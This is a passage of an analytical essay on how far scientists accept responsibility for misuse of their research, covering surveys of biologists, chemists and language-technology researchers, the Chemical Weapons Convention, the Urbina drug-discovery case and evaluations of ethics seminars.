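The gap between the 87 per cent who favoured self-assessment and the 15 per cent who changed something doesn't show that most scientists fail to act on their views, because a scientist whose work is useless to terrorists has nothing to change. Only 16 per cent of the active researchers thought their current work had dual-use potential. Among those, 38 per cent had made a change, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. The 62 per cent who hadn't may not have neglected anything, because a scientist can examine her project carefully and rightly decide to carry on as before.

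Scientists accepted self-assessment more readily than any other duty, but the survey's organisers never asked respondents whether they had examined their projects.

A US advisory board had listed seven kinds of experiment that might need special review, such as making a microbe resistant to drugs or easier to spread. Of the 82 respondents who said their current research included at least one of these, 30 per cent did not consider their work dual use. Some may have been right, since the list was meant to prompt a review and not every experiment on it is dangerous. But if these researchers alone had made the first assessment, their work would probably not have been reviewed further.

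### One university in 2022

Greene and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people do what they think they should. In January and February 2022 they emailed 347 people in life-science departments at one American research university, and 183 responded. They removed 56 who had rushed through the questions or failed an attention check, which left 127. To keep the survey short, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four sets of questions. About 35 people answered questions on laboratory accidents, about 35 on deliberate misuse of biological material from the lab, and 33 on information release, in which others use published results to cause harm. The remaining 22 answered different questions.

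Downstream misuse covers both stolen material and misused publications, so two of the three main groups are relevant here. The table shows the share of researchers who at least slightly agreed that considering the risk was unofficially their responsibility, and the share who had formal training about it. The last two columns show how many met their own standard by considering the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist in their research community should.

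| Risk | Accepted unofficial responsibility | Had training | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 71% | 70% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 82% | 13% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Information release | 93% | 7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

About four in five participants accepted responsibility for deliberate misuse, but only 2 of 31 thought about that risk as often as they believed a typical scientist should. Nearly everyone thought a typical researcher should consider each risk at least once a year, which is not an especially demanding standard. Asked about their own conduct, postdocs, students and staff most commonly answered that they never or almost never considered misuse or information release.

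The rise from 71 to 93 per cent down the second column is weak evidence of a real difference between the risks, because different people answered about each risk and there were only about 30 answers for each. Chance alone could easily move any of these figures by ten points. Greene and colleagues say that participants were more likely to meet their expectations for accidents than for either of the other risks. That is clearly true of deliberate misuse, but their counts for information release (8 of 28) are no worse than those for accidents (7 of 25). Participants thought about accidents more often, but they also held themselves to a higher standard for them.

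### Why people fall short of their own standards

Career pressure and the burden of addressing risks may explain why people neglect risk in general, but they can hardly explain why people neglect misuse more than accidents. On a scale from 1 (no burden) to 5 (a great deal), participants rated the burden of addressing deliberate misuse at 2.7 on average, only slightly above the 2.5 for accidents. Most participants felt that career pressure discouraged scientists from considering any of the three risks, and only seven thought it encouraged them. The average answers about career pressure were nearly identical for all three risks.

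The prompts to consider accidents and misuse differ much more. Most participants had attended training on accidents, which was compulsory for many, but very few had received any on misuse or information release. Large majorities said their lab meetings never or almost never covered these subjects. Similarly, Do and colleagues found that the computer scientists they interviewed considered unintended consequences only when a form or a conference required it. The difference in training doesn't prove that training would help, because accidents are also more familiar than misuse. Greene, Palmer and Relman had already argued in *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* (2023) that most efforts to improve biorisk management taught technical skills and largely ignored whether scientists wanted to use them.

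The timing of the prompt may matter too. Participants thought information release would be easiest to address while designing a study (2.4 on the five-point scale), harder during data collection (2.6) and hardest when writing up (3.3). The voice-cloning student, for example, can easily plan to give access only to clinics before she starts. If she makes the same decision a week before the conference, with the code finished and her supervisor waiting, she may lose the paper.

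Some participants may not have been falling short. The standard they gave was for a typical scientist in their community, and 71 of 91 said their own lab could do little or no harm even if it were careless. A scientist who thinks her lab is safer than most can consistently expect others to consider misuse every month and do so herself once a year. But few of these people had received any training that would help them judge the risk, so their confidence isn't very strong evidence that their labs were safe.

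How often researchers think about misuse is also an imperfect measure of how careful they are. A biologist who examines every new project once, thoroughly, may do more good than one who worries vaguely every week. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a future survey could ask about particular moments, such as hiring someone or submitting a grant proposal.

### Comparing faculty with other researchers

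Greene and colleagues conclude that faculty were more likely than other researchers to meet their own standards. The counts they report are very small, and they include no significance tests. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a rough idea of how easily chance could explain the differences.

The difference between faculty and others is largest for information release. Four of the six faculty who answered met their own standard, compared with four of the 22 others. If being faculty made no difference, the eight who met their standard would be a random selection from the 28, and on average fewer than two of them would be faculty. At least four would be faculty in 3.8 per cent of possible selections (119,196 of 3,108,105).

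The two-sided p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as unlikely as this one, in either direction, if there is no real difference. Here it is also 0.04, because no result in the other direction is as unlikely as this one. Even a selection with no faculty would occur about 10 per cent of the time. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The same calculation gives 0.30 for accidents and 0.41 for deliberate misuse.

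The one significant result is fragile. If one faculty member had answered differently, so that three of the six met their standard, the p-value would have been 0.14. There were also three tests, which raises the probability of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance to as much as 14 per cent.

But the two high p-values don't show that faculty and other researchers behave alike. With only six or seven faculty in a group, the test would usually miss even a large difference. Each participant answered about only one risk, so the groups can also reasonably be combined. Eight of 19 faculty met their own standard, compared with 9 of 65 other researchers (p of about 0.02), which is somewhat better evidence that faculty do differ. The cause could be rank, age or experience, because almost all the faculty were over 40 and almost all the others were younger.

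Small samples are much better for showing that something is rare than for comparing two groups. Only one of the 24 non-faculty who answered about deliberate misuse met their own standard. If those 24 were a random sample of a larger population, the share of that population meeting their own standard would probably be below about 21 per cent. For faculty, four out of six met their own standard on information release, and the same method gives a range from 22 to 96 per cent. So it is fairly safe to say that most junior researchers like these fall short of their own standard on misuse, but the faculty range is too wide to show how many professors meet theirs on information release.

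### Language-technology researchers in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing behind translation programs and chatbots. They analysed only the 327 respondents they considered active researchers, who had recently published at least two papers with the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use to do harm. They could decline to take a side, but there was no neutral answer.

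Of those who took a side, 59 per cent agreed. Women agreed more often than men (74 per cent compared with 53 per cent). But across the whole survey, Michael and colleagues found more disagreement within demographic groups than between them, so gender is a poor guide to a researcher's opinion.

Michael and colleagues meant the statement to measure how far researchers feel responsible for downstream misuse, but they admit that it is vague. Agreeing with it also means accepting much more than a duty to consider misuse. The voice-cloning student might think hard about fraud, restrict access, and decide that the benefit to patients justifies a release. She would have accepted responsibility but would probably disagree with the statement. Someone else might agree with it because he has never imagined that his own systems could do harm.

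The association's code of ethics asks computing professionals to consider whether people will use the results of their work in socially responsible ways. A question about that duty would probably have produced a figure closer to the 87 per cent of life scientists who favoured self-assessment. The difference between 59 and 87 per cent is therefore not evidence that computer scientists care less about misuse than life scientists do.

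Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree. The average prediction was 57 per cent, which was almost exactly right. Respondents were badly wrong on other questions. For example, they expected 47 per cent to believe that larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did.

These predictions concern an injunctive norm, meaning what people believe their colleagues think one ought to do. They matter for Greene and colleagues' advice to biologists, which is to tell scientists that most of their colleagues also feel responsible for managing risk. That might encourage people who wrongly think they are alone. NLP researchers had little misperception to correct, at least on average, because they already knew that their field was divided.

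Respondents to this survey did not have to say what they did about misuse or whether they had ever released anything risky. They answered in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, so the figures are a poor guide to what the field thinks now.

### Answers that make people look good

Social desirability bias almost certainly affected all three surveys, but none of them measured it. The figures for accepting a duty are probably too high. People may also exaggerate what they do, and a claim such as "I limited my conversations about my research" is hard to check.

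The effect on the gap that Greene and colleagues found is less clear. If participants overstated how often they considered misuse, the true gap is larger. But they may also have overstated how often a typical scientist should consider it, because a high standard sounds better, and that would have the opposite effect. Participants' admissions that they never consider misuse are probably more reliable than the standards they gave, because few people who think about misuse every month would claim that they never do, especially in an anonymous survey.

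The order of questions in 2007 may have made the answers a little more accurate. Respondents reported what they had done about misuse before they saw any statement about what scientists ought to do, so they were under less pressure to make their reported conduct match a principle they had just endorsed. But they learned from the introduction that federal agencies were planning guidelines and that policymakers would see the results. Anyone who disliked regulation therefore had a good reason to suggest that scientists could be trusted to govern themselves.

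Michael and colleagues suspect something similar in their own field and advise readers to treat the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher who agrees that releasing a harmful system is unethical may be giving her considered view or siding with colleagues whose politics she shares.

### Who declines to answer

The 2007 survey had the lower response rate of the two biology surveys, so its results could be far off. It reached 9,716 scientists, not counting addresses that didn't work, and 260 reported changing their research, which was 15 per cent of those who answered. The true figure would be under 3 per cent if none of the scientists who didn't answer had changed their research, and 85 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

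To protect anonymity, the AAAS had separated its members' names from their answers, so the committee could not check how respondents differed from those who did not reply. But microbiologists made up 6 per cent of the scientists approached and 10 per cent of the respondents who stated their field. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates, whereas the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally be doing so at the time. Some respondents may have misunderstood the term or been describing work from before the rules, but people with dangerous material in their laboratories also seem to have been more inclined to reply.

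That bias may not matter much. If only 5 per cent of life scientists do dual-use work, rather than the 16 per cent in the survey, the overall share who had changed their research would fall from 15 to about 12 per cent. This assumes the same rates as in the survey, 38 per cent among scientists who do dual-use work and 11 per cent among the others. A worse problem is that, within each group, scientists who worry about misuse may be more likely to open an email about it. Adjusting for type of research would not correct this. Opponents of regulation also had a reason to reply, which may have lowered the support for federal oversight that the survey measured.

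Greene and colleagues had a better response rate, at 53 per cent. They expect that the people who ignored their emails were busy or uninterested, and so even less likely to think about misuse. That is plausible, and it would make their gloomier findings too optimistic, if anything. Removing people who rushed or didn't pay attention probably had the same effect. Even so, the results describe 127 of the 347 people they approached, at one prestigious university where few worked with very dangerous organisms.

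About 5 per cent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified for the NLP survey answered it. More than a third of respondents had heard about it through Twitter. The organisers promised to give $10 to charity for each person who took part, which may have appealed most to people who already worried about doing good. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of the association's members. Researchers in China made up 3 per cent of respondents, or about ten of the 327, but 9 per cent of members.

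## Field of research and how visible its hazards are

In the 2007 survey of American life scientists, people who thought their own work had dual-use potential were more than three times as likely as the rest to have changed it because of concerns about misuse. So it matters whether researchers see a danger in their work, and that may depend on their field. One explanation is that researchers accept responsibility if their field has a recognised weapon or a famous disaster, and otherwise assume that the danger lies in somebody else's field. Virologists know about bird flu and chemists know about poison gas, but developers of translation software have no comparable example.

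The idea that researchers in fields with more visible hazards are more likely to accept responsibility for misuse is probably partly right. Biologists who work with dangerous microbes seem to think about misuse more than other biologists. But a well-known danger can also reassure researchers whose work looks different from it. There is very little evidence about chemists, who should provide the best test of the idea.

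### Swiss biologists

In 2016 the Swiss Academy of Sciences invited life scientists to discuss the misuse of research, hoping to write a code of conduct with them. About a quarter of the 46 participants studied viruses or bacteria, and the others worked on subjects ranging from immunology to plant biology. According to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, awareness of potential misuse was highest among scientists who worked with harmful agents, such as influenza viruses, and among some synthetic biologists. They said they considered misuse when designing and carrying out experiments, and often discussed it with colleagues. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their peers and students, and even among biosafety officers and their institutes' managers.

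The explanation predicts this pattern, but the organisers gave no counts for each field, and people from the other fields were partly guessing what their colleagues thought. The synthetic biologists are also hard to explain, because the only large-scale misuse of research that participants could point to, the anthrax letters of 2001, had nothing to do with synthetic biology. However, policymakers had worried for years that terrorists might exploit synthetic biologists' work. If enough outsiders expect a disaster, that may make a field's hazards visible to its researchers even when the field hasn't had one.

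Other biologists get less of this attention, even if their work could be misused. SCNAT's web page *The potential for misuse in life sciences research needs to be discussed* lists less obvious examples, including brain-enhancing drugs, cell toxins for treating cancer and ways of delivering genes into the body. A biologist testing a toxin on tumours has little reason to think of it as a weapon unless somebody raises the subject.

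### Comparing one's work with a famous danger

*Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (Engel-Glatter and Ienca, 2017) describes 19 interviews with microbiologists and virologists in Switzerland, held between October 2012 and February 2013, a few months after the two papers on altered bird flu viruses came out. All the interviewees had followed the controversy. The publicity probably helped make them aware of it, since earlier studies had found most life scientists unaware of such debates. However, those studies covered life scientists in general, who have less reason than virologists to follow news about viruses.

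Yet almost none of the 19 had considered how their own work could be misused. Some said their microbe caused only mild disease or did not infect people. Others said they studied how a microbe interacts with its host and did not engineer it. Most pointed out they did no gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities, as the bird flu experiments did.

They may well have been right, because none of their projects met the official American definition of research of concern. But Engel-Glatter and Ienca suspect that this narrow definition is one reason scientists don't look further. One interviewee recognised a project's dual-use potential only during the interview. The project had found strains of a dangerous pathogen that one of the available detection methods would miss. The scientist had wanted to show the method's limits, but the result might also interest someone who hoped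 to avoid detection.

The bird flu controversy therefore seems to have taught scientists that people might misuse research, while also giving them an extreme example that made their own projects look harmless. Such a comparison can be a form of moral disengagement, but it can also be accurate. Even so, a project can be much less dangerous than altered bird flu and still deserve some thought about misuse.

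The interviewees were also divided about responsibility. Most did not hold individual scientists responsible for later misuse, and one compared them to the inventors of the car, whom nobody blames for road deaths. Another said, "If one day something goes wrong, it would clearly be my responsibility." The interviewees were readier to accept scrutiny beforehand than blame afterwards, since 17 of the 19 favoured some regulation of dual-use research. One did not object to explaining a project's ethical issues to a funder, as a way to "return the responsibility to me".

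The pathogen researchers of 2016 said they routinely considered misuse, while those of 2012 and 2013 had hardly thought about it. Three more years of debate may have contributed to the difference. The setting may also have mattered, because few people will admit in front of colleagues, at a meeting about a code of conduct, that they have never thought about misuse.

Some participants in 2016 may also have been thinking of accidents. They said their laboratories' strict biosafety measures also covered much of the risk of misuse. All of the earlier interviewees had thought about accidents, which Swiss law regulates tightly, and several confused accidents with misuse. German has one word, *Biosicherheit*, for both biosafety and biosecurity, but some people who didn't speak German confused them too.

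### Chemistry's recognised weapon

Chemistry has been known to produce weapons for more than a century. Matoušek notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Role of Engineers and Scientists* that famous chemists invented chemical weapons and directly developed their first mass use. He thinks this is true of no other military technology. The first mass use was at Ypres in April 1915. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus killed about 1,000 people, mostly civilians, according to Chemistry International's *Multiple Uses of Chemicals* (2014).

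Chemists are also subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies to far more of them than the few who might handle nerve agents. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Because of this rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, a chemist can't rule out a connection with chemical weapons just by checking that a substance isn't on a list.

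In 2015 more than 30 chemists and other specialists from over 20 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the guidelines, chemists should know that chemicals can serve as weapons, work to prevent the misuse of chemicals and scientific knowledge, protect their materials from theft and report misuse to the authorities. Supervisors should also make sure that their staff do not use chemicals or equipment to cause harm. These duties are much more specific than the line about socially responsible use in the code of ethics for language-technology researchers. But the guidelines are voluntary, and they record what a few dozen committed people thought chemists should do, so they don't show whether most chemists accept these duties.

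### Whether chemists saw the treaty as other people's business

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the main international organisation of chemists, was at first reluctant to deal with chemical weapons. Sydnes (2025), a former IUPAC president, recounts this from the union's archives in *IUPAC and OPCW*. In 1989 the Association of Greek Chemists asked IUPAC to discuss a ban on chemical weapons. The secretary general doubted that the statutes allowed IUPAC to do much, and suggested sending the request to the International Council of Scientific Unions, which he described as having "the role of the social conscience of science". IUPAC did so, and the council gave the request to an ethics committee, which did nothing.

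In 1991 some of the union's chemists formed a group to study how to destroy chemical weapons. The union gave the group no money for two years, and then gave it $2,000. When the OPCW wanted scientific advice in 2001, the union's president opposed giving it. He changed his mind after a colleague asked how it would look if some arbitrary group of chemists wrote the report instead. In 2007 another president wanted to end the collaboration after a joint workshop lost money.

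Sydnes, who sat on the executive committee in 2001, never found out why the union's leaders were so reluctant. They seem to have wanted to leave chemistry's best-known hazard to somebody else, though legal limits and tight budgets may explain some of this. The officers of an international union are also not typical chemists, so their reluctance may not reflect the profession's views.

There is a little evidence about chemists more widely. In July 2005 the OPCW and IUPAC brought 27 people from 18 countries to Oxford to discuss education and codes of conduct. Pearson and Mahaffy (2006) report in *Education, outreach, and codes of conduct to further the norms and obligations* that the participants thought many people knew of some treaty on chemical weapons but most could not say what it prohibited. The participants proposed to judge any teaching partly by whether it convinced audiences that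 the treaty was relevant to them. They apparently believed that many chemists thought the treaty did not concern them, though this was specialists' impression, not a survey result.

The participants also examined four codes of conduct, three of them from chemical societies in the United States, Britain and Australia. None mentioned the Convention. The wording they suggested for future codes included a statement that good intentions do not excuse anyone from the responsibility to reduce misuse.

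Chemists have an excuse for leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention to others, because governments sign it, national authorities apply it and inspectors visit the factories. Miller (2018) argues in *Chemical industry* that controlling misuse in chemistry is a collective responsibility, which many people and institutions can fulfil only together. That seems correct, but a university chemist can easily conclude that the inspectors are taking care of it, much as some computer scientists assume that the ethics board has checked everything.

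Since 2001 the OPCW has tried to change this through education. In the OPCW's *Education and Engagement* (2014), a working group recommended that teachers introduce chemical weapons as one of the "multiple uses" of chemicals, to emphasise that most chemicals are beneficial. The OPCW and IUPAC built a teaching website on the same principle. In April 2022 the OPCW organised training for students and young researchers (*Training prepares next generation uphold Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2022).

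In *Mainstreaming Multiple Uses of Chemicals in Chemistry Teacher Education Programs of Africa* (2016), Temechegn Engida, an Ethiopian specialist in chemistry education, defends the emphasis on good uses. He says that the public already associates chemistry with fires and explosions, and that people will ignore a teacher who also brings up chemical weapons. If he is right, a very visible hazard can make people less willing to discuss it.

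### The missing surveys of chemists

In about 2012 Malcolm Dando, a professor of international security, complained in Chemistry World's *Are we sufficiently aware of the potential for chemistry to be misused?* that nobody had studied chemists' awareness as closely as biologists'. He thought, from anecdotes, that chemists were unlikely to know more about their responsibilities than biologists did. Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Convention, a Treaty for the Future?* includes a similar claim that many chemistry graduates know little about how chemicals relate to the treaty, because most countries leave the subject out of university courses. Surveys that could confirm these impressions still seem very rare.

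In 2015, Engida gave an eight-question test to 52 secondary-school pupils, 5 of their teachers and 11 university lecturers in Ethiopia. The questions included whether beneficial substances can be used to make chemical weapons. Most of the lecturers scored about 20 per cent, and some teachers did worse than their pupils.

These scores are suspiciously low. All the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, and his multiple-choice example has four options. Someone who guessed every answer would get between two and four right on average, but 20 per cent is fewer than two. Either the lecturers held mistaken beliefs, or they left questions blank, or something was wrong with the test. Another question was whether a chemical's danger depends on how people use it, and it is hard to believe that many chemistry lecturers think it doesn't.

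Even a perfect test of this kind would measure knowledge, not acceptance of responsibility. So there is no good basis for saying that chemists accept more or less responsibility than biologists, or that the treaty has changed their attitudes. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking a chemistry department Greene and colleagues' questions.

### Language-technology researchers on dual use

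*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee et al., 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology, a field that had no treaty and no comparable disaster at the time. The survey ran from April to June 2022 and, judging from the reported percentages, received about 48 complete responses. Most came from academics, and nearly all came from Europe and North America.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, and 46 per cent said they thought about it often or always. Thirty-two per cent said they did nothing to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, at 23 per cent, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Respondents readily named possible harms, including disinformation, surveillance, fraud and the oppression of minorities.

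These answers look better than those of the Swiss virologists, even though this field has had no famous disaster, which suggests that researchers don't need one to see a hazard in their own work. But ticking "important" on a form takes less thought than answering an interviewer, and a survey about misuse probably attracted people who already cared about it. Not all respondents did, and one wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Like Michael and colleagues' survey, this one predates ChatGPT, and awareness has probably risen since.

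Kaffee and colleagues also asked people how vulnerable the tasks they worked on were to misuse, from 1 to 5, where 5 meant very vulnerable. These are the averages for each area of research:

| Area | Vulnerability to misuse |
|---|---|
| Applications | 4.3 |
| Ethics | 4.1 |
| Psycholinguistics (language and the mind) | 4.0 |
| Text generation | 3.8 |
| Dialogue systems | 3.8 |
| Translation and work across languages | 3.3 |
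| Machine-learning methods | 3.2 |
| Data sets and evaluation | 3.1 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 3.0 |
| Information extraction | 2.8 |
| Search and text mining | 2.7 |

Researchers who worked on applications gave the highest scores, and those who worked on methods, data sets or interpretability gave lower ones. This would be expected if hazards are easier to see in a finished product. But the two lowest scores were for information extraction and text mining, which respondents themselves linked to surveillance, so the pattern has clear exceptions. Each area also had few raters, who were rating their own work. The high score for ethics may just mean that people who study ethics worry more.

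### Why general methods hide their uses

The voice-cloning student can picture the misuse of her model fairly easily. Suppose the student at the next desk has invented a way to train any model with half the usual data. His method would improve her voice model, a program that detects tumours and a program that picks out dissidents' messages, but his code is specific to none of these uses. Somebody else would also have to supply the data and the purpose for each harmful use, so he doesn't see those uses while he works.

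Kaffee and colleagues cite the argument that most machine learning is similarly general and suits countless purposes. The second student may contribute to more misuse in total than the first, because so many people can use his method, but he contributes only a little to each case. He will probably describe the danger as that of machine learning in general, as a researcher with a similarly general method did to Widder and Nafus. That description is accurate but doesn't suggest anything specific he could do.

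Chemicals also have many uses, so the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose. That works well for judging someone who is already making a weapon, but it is less helpful to an inventor, who has to guess other people's purposes years in advance. Biologists and chemists can at least start with official lists of dangerous microbes and substances, whereas language-technology researchers in 2022 had no equivalent.

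Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist on which researchers would state whether anyone could use their work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. This might help the voice-cloning student, who may have thought only of fraud. The second student would have to answer yes to all four questions, but so would researchers working on nearly any general method, so he could not learn from the checklist whether his own method is unusually risky.

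### Drug designers and their own model

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in 2022 by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, describes a test at the small American company where Urbina worked, which used machine learning to design medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology might be misused. The company's researchers had never seriously considered the question. To prepare, they tested whether their model could generate poisons instead of medicines. Within hours it had generated thousands, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and producing a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, but the result alarmed them.

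These researchers knew about toxic chemicals, because part of their job was to predict which molecules would be poisonous so that they could avoid them. But they worked at computers, and they associated security with laboratories that handle dangerous substances. They also tended, as is common in machine learning, to regard a model as a tool for its intended purpose. Both views allowed them to leave the hazard to others, either the people who handled chemicals or whoever misused a program. They later suggested that companies like theirs adopt a code of conduct modelled on the Hague guidelines.

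This is a single case, reported by the people it surprised. Drug designers who had seen the danger years earlier would have had no such surprise to report. Still, it shows that researchers can overlook how their work could be misused, even when it could help to make a recognised weapon. Kaffee and colleagues cite the case among earlier discussions of dual use in AI, and remark that such discussions rarely include language technology. Perhaps AI researchers found misuse easiest to take seriously when their work involved a weapon already covered by a treaty.

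### Whether cautious people choose hazardous fields

Any difference between fields could instead arise because hazardous work attracts careful people, or because laboratories select them. The staff of a high-security laboratory might think about misuse more than botanists do because they were more cautious to begin with. Engel-Glatter and Ienca cite a 2005 British study by McLeish and Nightingale of life scientists who worked with legally controlled agents. Most of these scientists thought regulation of dual-use research was worth considering, particularly more screening of staff. Screening is a form of selection, but mainly by identifying people who might be dangerous themselves rather than people who worry about misuse by others.

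Selection could also have the opposite effect, if researchers who worry about misuse leave hazardous fields. Nearly a quarter of the respondents to the language-technology survey said they tried to prevent misuse by choosing safer tasks, and some of the American life scientists in 2007 had dropped projects. Suppose that 200 biologists begin work on dangerous microbes, and half of them accept a duty to consider misuse. If 50 of those 100 leave because the work worries them, along with 10 of the others, only 50 of the remaining 140 accept the duty. Acceptance has fallen from 50 to 36 per cent without anyone changing their mind. In a survey of the field, its hazards would then seem to make researchers less likely to accept the duty.

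The best way to separate these explanations would be to follow the same people as a hazard becomes more visible, and two of the cases above come close. Most of the Swiss virologists had presumably chosen their field before the bird flu papers appeared, so they can't have chosen it because of that controversy. The drug designers stayed in the same jobs and began to take misuse seriously after an invitation to a conference. In both cases people learned about a hazard after entering the field, so selection can't fully explain differences in awareness. It could still explain differences in how far researchers accept a duty, because none of these studies measured acceptance both before and after the hazard became more visible.

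## Training and ethics teaching

In Greene and colleagues' survey, most life scientists had received training on laboratory accidents, but very few had received any on misuse. Governments have long hoped that teaching scientists about misuse would work as a remedy. At a 2005 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, Germany proposed a licence for people who work with disease-causing microbes. Applicants would have to study the treaty, risk assessment and ethical decision-making (Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, 2006, *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*).

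Most evaluations of ethics teaching measure what researchers know and what they think they ought to do, rather than what they do, and stop within about six months. They suggest that people learn the facts easily and often come to see ethical questions as more relevant to their work. There is very little evidence that courses change conduct, and most of the better studies aren't about misuse.

### Seminars in biology departments

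Between October 2004 and May 2005, Malcolm Dando and the sociologist Brian Rappert held 25 seminars on the misuse of biology, 24 at British universities and one in Germany. They held these in departments' regular seminar series so that scientists who saw no connection between their work and weapons would come anyway. On average, about 25 people attended. Dando and Rappert showed a slide, asked a question about it and let the audience argue, and they tried not to give their own opinions.

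Dando and Rappert's main example was a mousepox experiment published in 2001. Australian researchers had added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus overcame the natural resistance of some mice. This raised the worry that somebody might do the same to smallpox. Dando and Rappert asked whether the Australians should have done the experiment, whether they should have published it in a scientific journal, and whether one of them should have discussed it in the magazine *New Scientist*.

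Specialists in biological weapons talked about this experiment constantly. But Dando and Rappert (2005), in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, say it would have been extremely unusual for more than 10 per cent of an audience to have heard of it. Participants almost never mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention, and those who did rarely understood it.

Dando and Rappert also counted the arguments participants made in 15 of the seminars. Seven arguments, all against new controls, came up more than ten times each. Participants said that someone would do a contentious experiment sooner or later, that the results would get out whether or not a journal printed them, and that academics had to publish to keep their funding. The other four were objections to a national review system: nobody could make the judgements objectively, it would hold up good research, people would evade it, and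 British biology had too many rules already.

Dando and Rappert also found it hard to discuss the belief that science is inevitable. The conversation tended to stop when they showed a slide that openly challenged it. They got further by waiting until someone mentioned research funding and then asking how a line of work could be inevitable if it depended on what funders chose to pay for. Teachers may therefore have more success getting scientists to examine a belief if they ask a question at the right moment instead of arguing against it.

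### Better-informed audiences

Rappert and Dando then took the seminar to other countries. These are the numbers up to the autumn of 2006, with Rappert and colleagues' impressions of the discussions:

| Country | Seminars | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 24 | Mostly against limits on research or publication |
| United States | 12 | Better informed, but with similar answers |
| South Africa | 7 | Strongly for controls in two seminars, strongly against in three |
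| Netherlands | 4 | Slightly more willing to reconsider what to publish |
| Finland | 2 | Broadly as in Britain |
| Germany | 1 | Much as in Britain |

More seminars followed, and the Indian defence institute IDSA (2024) puts the number in the initial series at ninety.

The American seminars are the most useful for separating knowledge of the issue from acceptance of responsibility. Several people in a typical American audience already knew about the policy debates or the history of biological weapons. In all 24 British seminars, only 19 people mentioned such information, and three of them got it wrong. Yet the Americans responded in broadly the same way as everyone else. If ignorance were the main reason for opposing controls, the Americans should have opposed them less.

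One weakness of this comparison is that nearly all the American organisations received money for research on defence against biological weapons. That funding probably explains why their staff knew more, but it also gave them a reason to dislike restrictions, which could have cancelled out any extra concern that came from knowing more.

By contrast, the audience at one British seminar, mostly first-year biology students, favoured limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and introducing oversight. Scientists may learn during their training to object to restrictions. But the students also had no research of their own to lose, and a few confident speakers may have swayed the room. One such seminar is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

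In South Africa, participants in five of the seven seminars questioned the organisers' motives. Some thought bioterrorism was an American obsession and treated the visitors as its agents. That almost never happened in the other countries. So the same slides can have different effects depending on whom the audience thinks the teacher represents.

Rappert and colleagues concluded that the seminars raised awareness effectively but were too slow to reach large numbers of scientists. The seminars did raise awareness in the limited sense that participants who had never heard of the mousepox experiment learned of it. But the researchers did not measure participants' opinions before and after the seminars or check whether participants later acted differently. They inferred the audiences' attitudes from the people who chose to speak.

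Supporting controls is also different from accepting responsibility. A biologist can oppose a national review board and still examine each of her own projects for possible misuse. Rappert and colleagues ask whether education should tell scientists what to think or help them decide for themselves. If the aim is to help them decide, a scientist who keeps her opinion but has better reasons for it after the seminar has still learned what the teachers intended.

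### American national laboratories

In autumn 2006, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) ran discussion sessions on misuse for the US Department of Energy at nine national laboratories. Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, surveyed people at those laboratories to find out what the sessions had achieved. Their invitation reached 173 people, who could pass it on to others. Only 47 people gave usable answers; 27 had attended the sessions and 20 had not.

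These scientists knew far more than the British audiences. Forty-two of the 47 said they were familiar with the Biological Weapons Convention. But nobody had tested them before the sessions, and they had other reasons to know about the convention. Half thought their current work had dual-use potential, and 57 per cent had worked with government-regulated microbes or toxins.

The respondents' opinions were much like those of other American life scientists. Twenty-eight per cent thought that greater federal oversight would reduce the danger from dual-use research, compared with 26 per cent who supported greater oversight in the 2007 national survey. Burkbank and colleagues noticed only one difference between attendees and non-attendees: 12 of 26 attendees favoured restrictions on discussing research details in personal communication, compared with 5 of 20 non-attendees. A difference at least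 that unlikely would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test), and they had also asked about many other measures.

Thirty-six people in the survey reported that worries about bioterrorism had not led them to change their research in the previous two years. Eleven had made a change, most often by saying less about their work, and three of them named the PNNL training as a reason. If all three attended, the training contributed to a change for 3 of the 27 attendees.

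Some of these scientists would probably have made changes even without training. In the 2007 survey, 38 per cent of scientists with dual-use projects and 11 per cent of the others had done so. At those rates, a group divided equally between the two would average about 24 per cent, and the figure in the national laboratories was 23 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two surveys did not ask exactly the same question, but there is no sign that the sessions made people act more cautiously overall.

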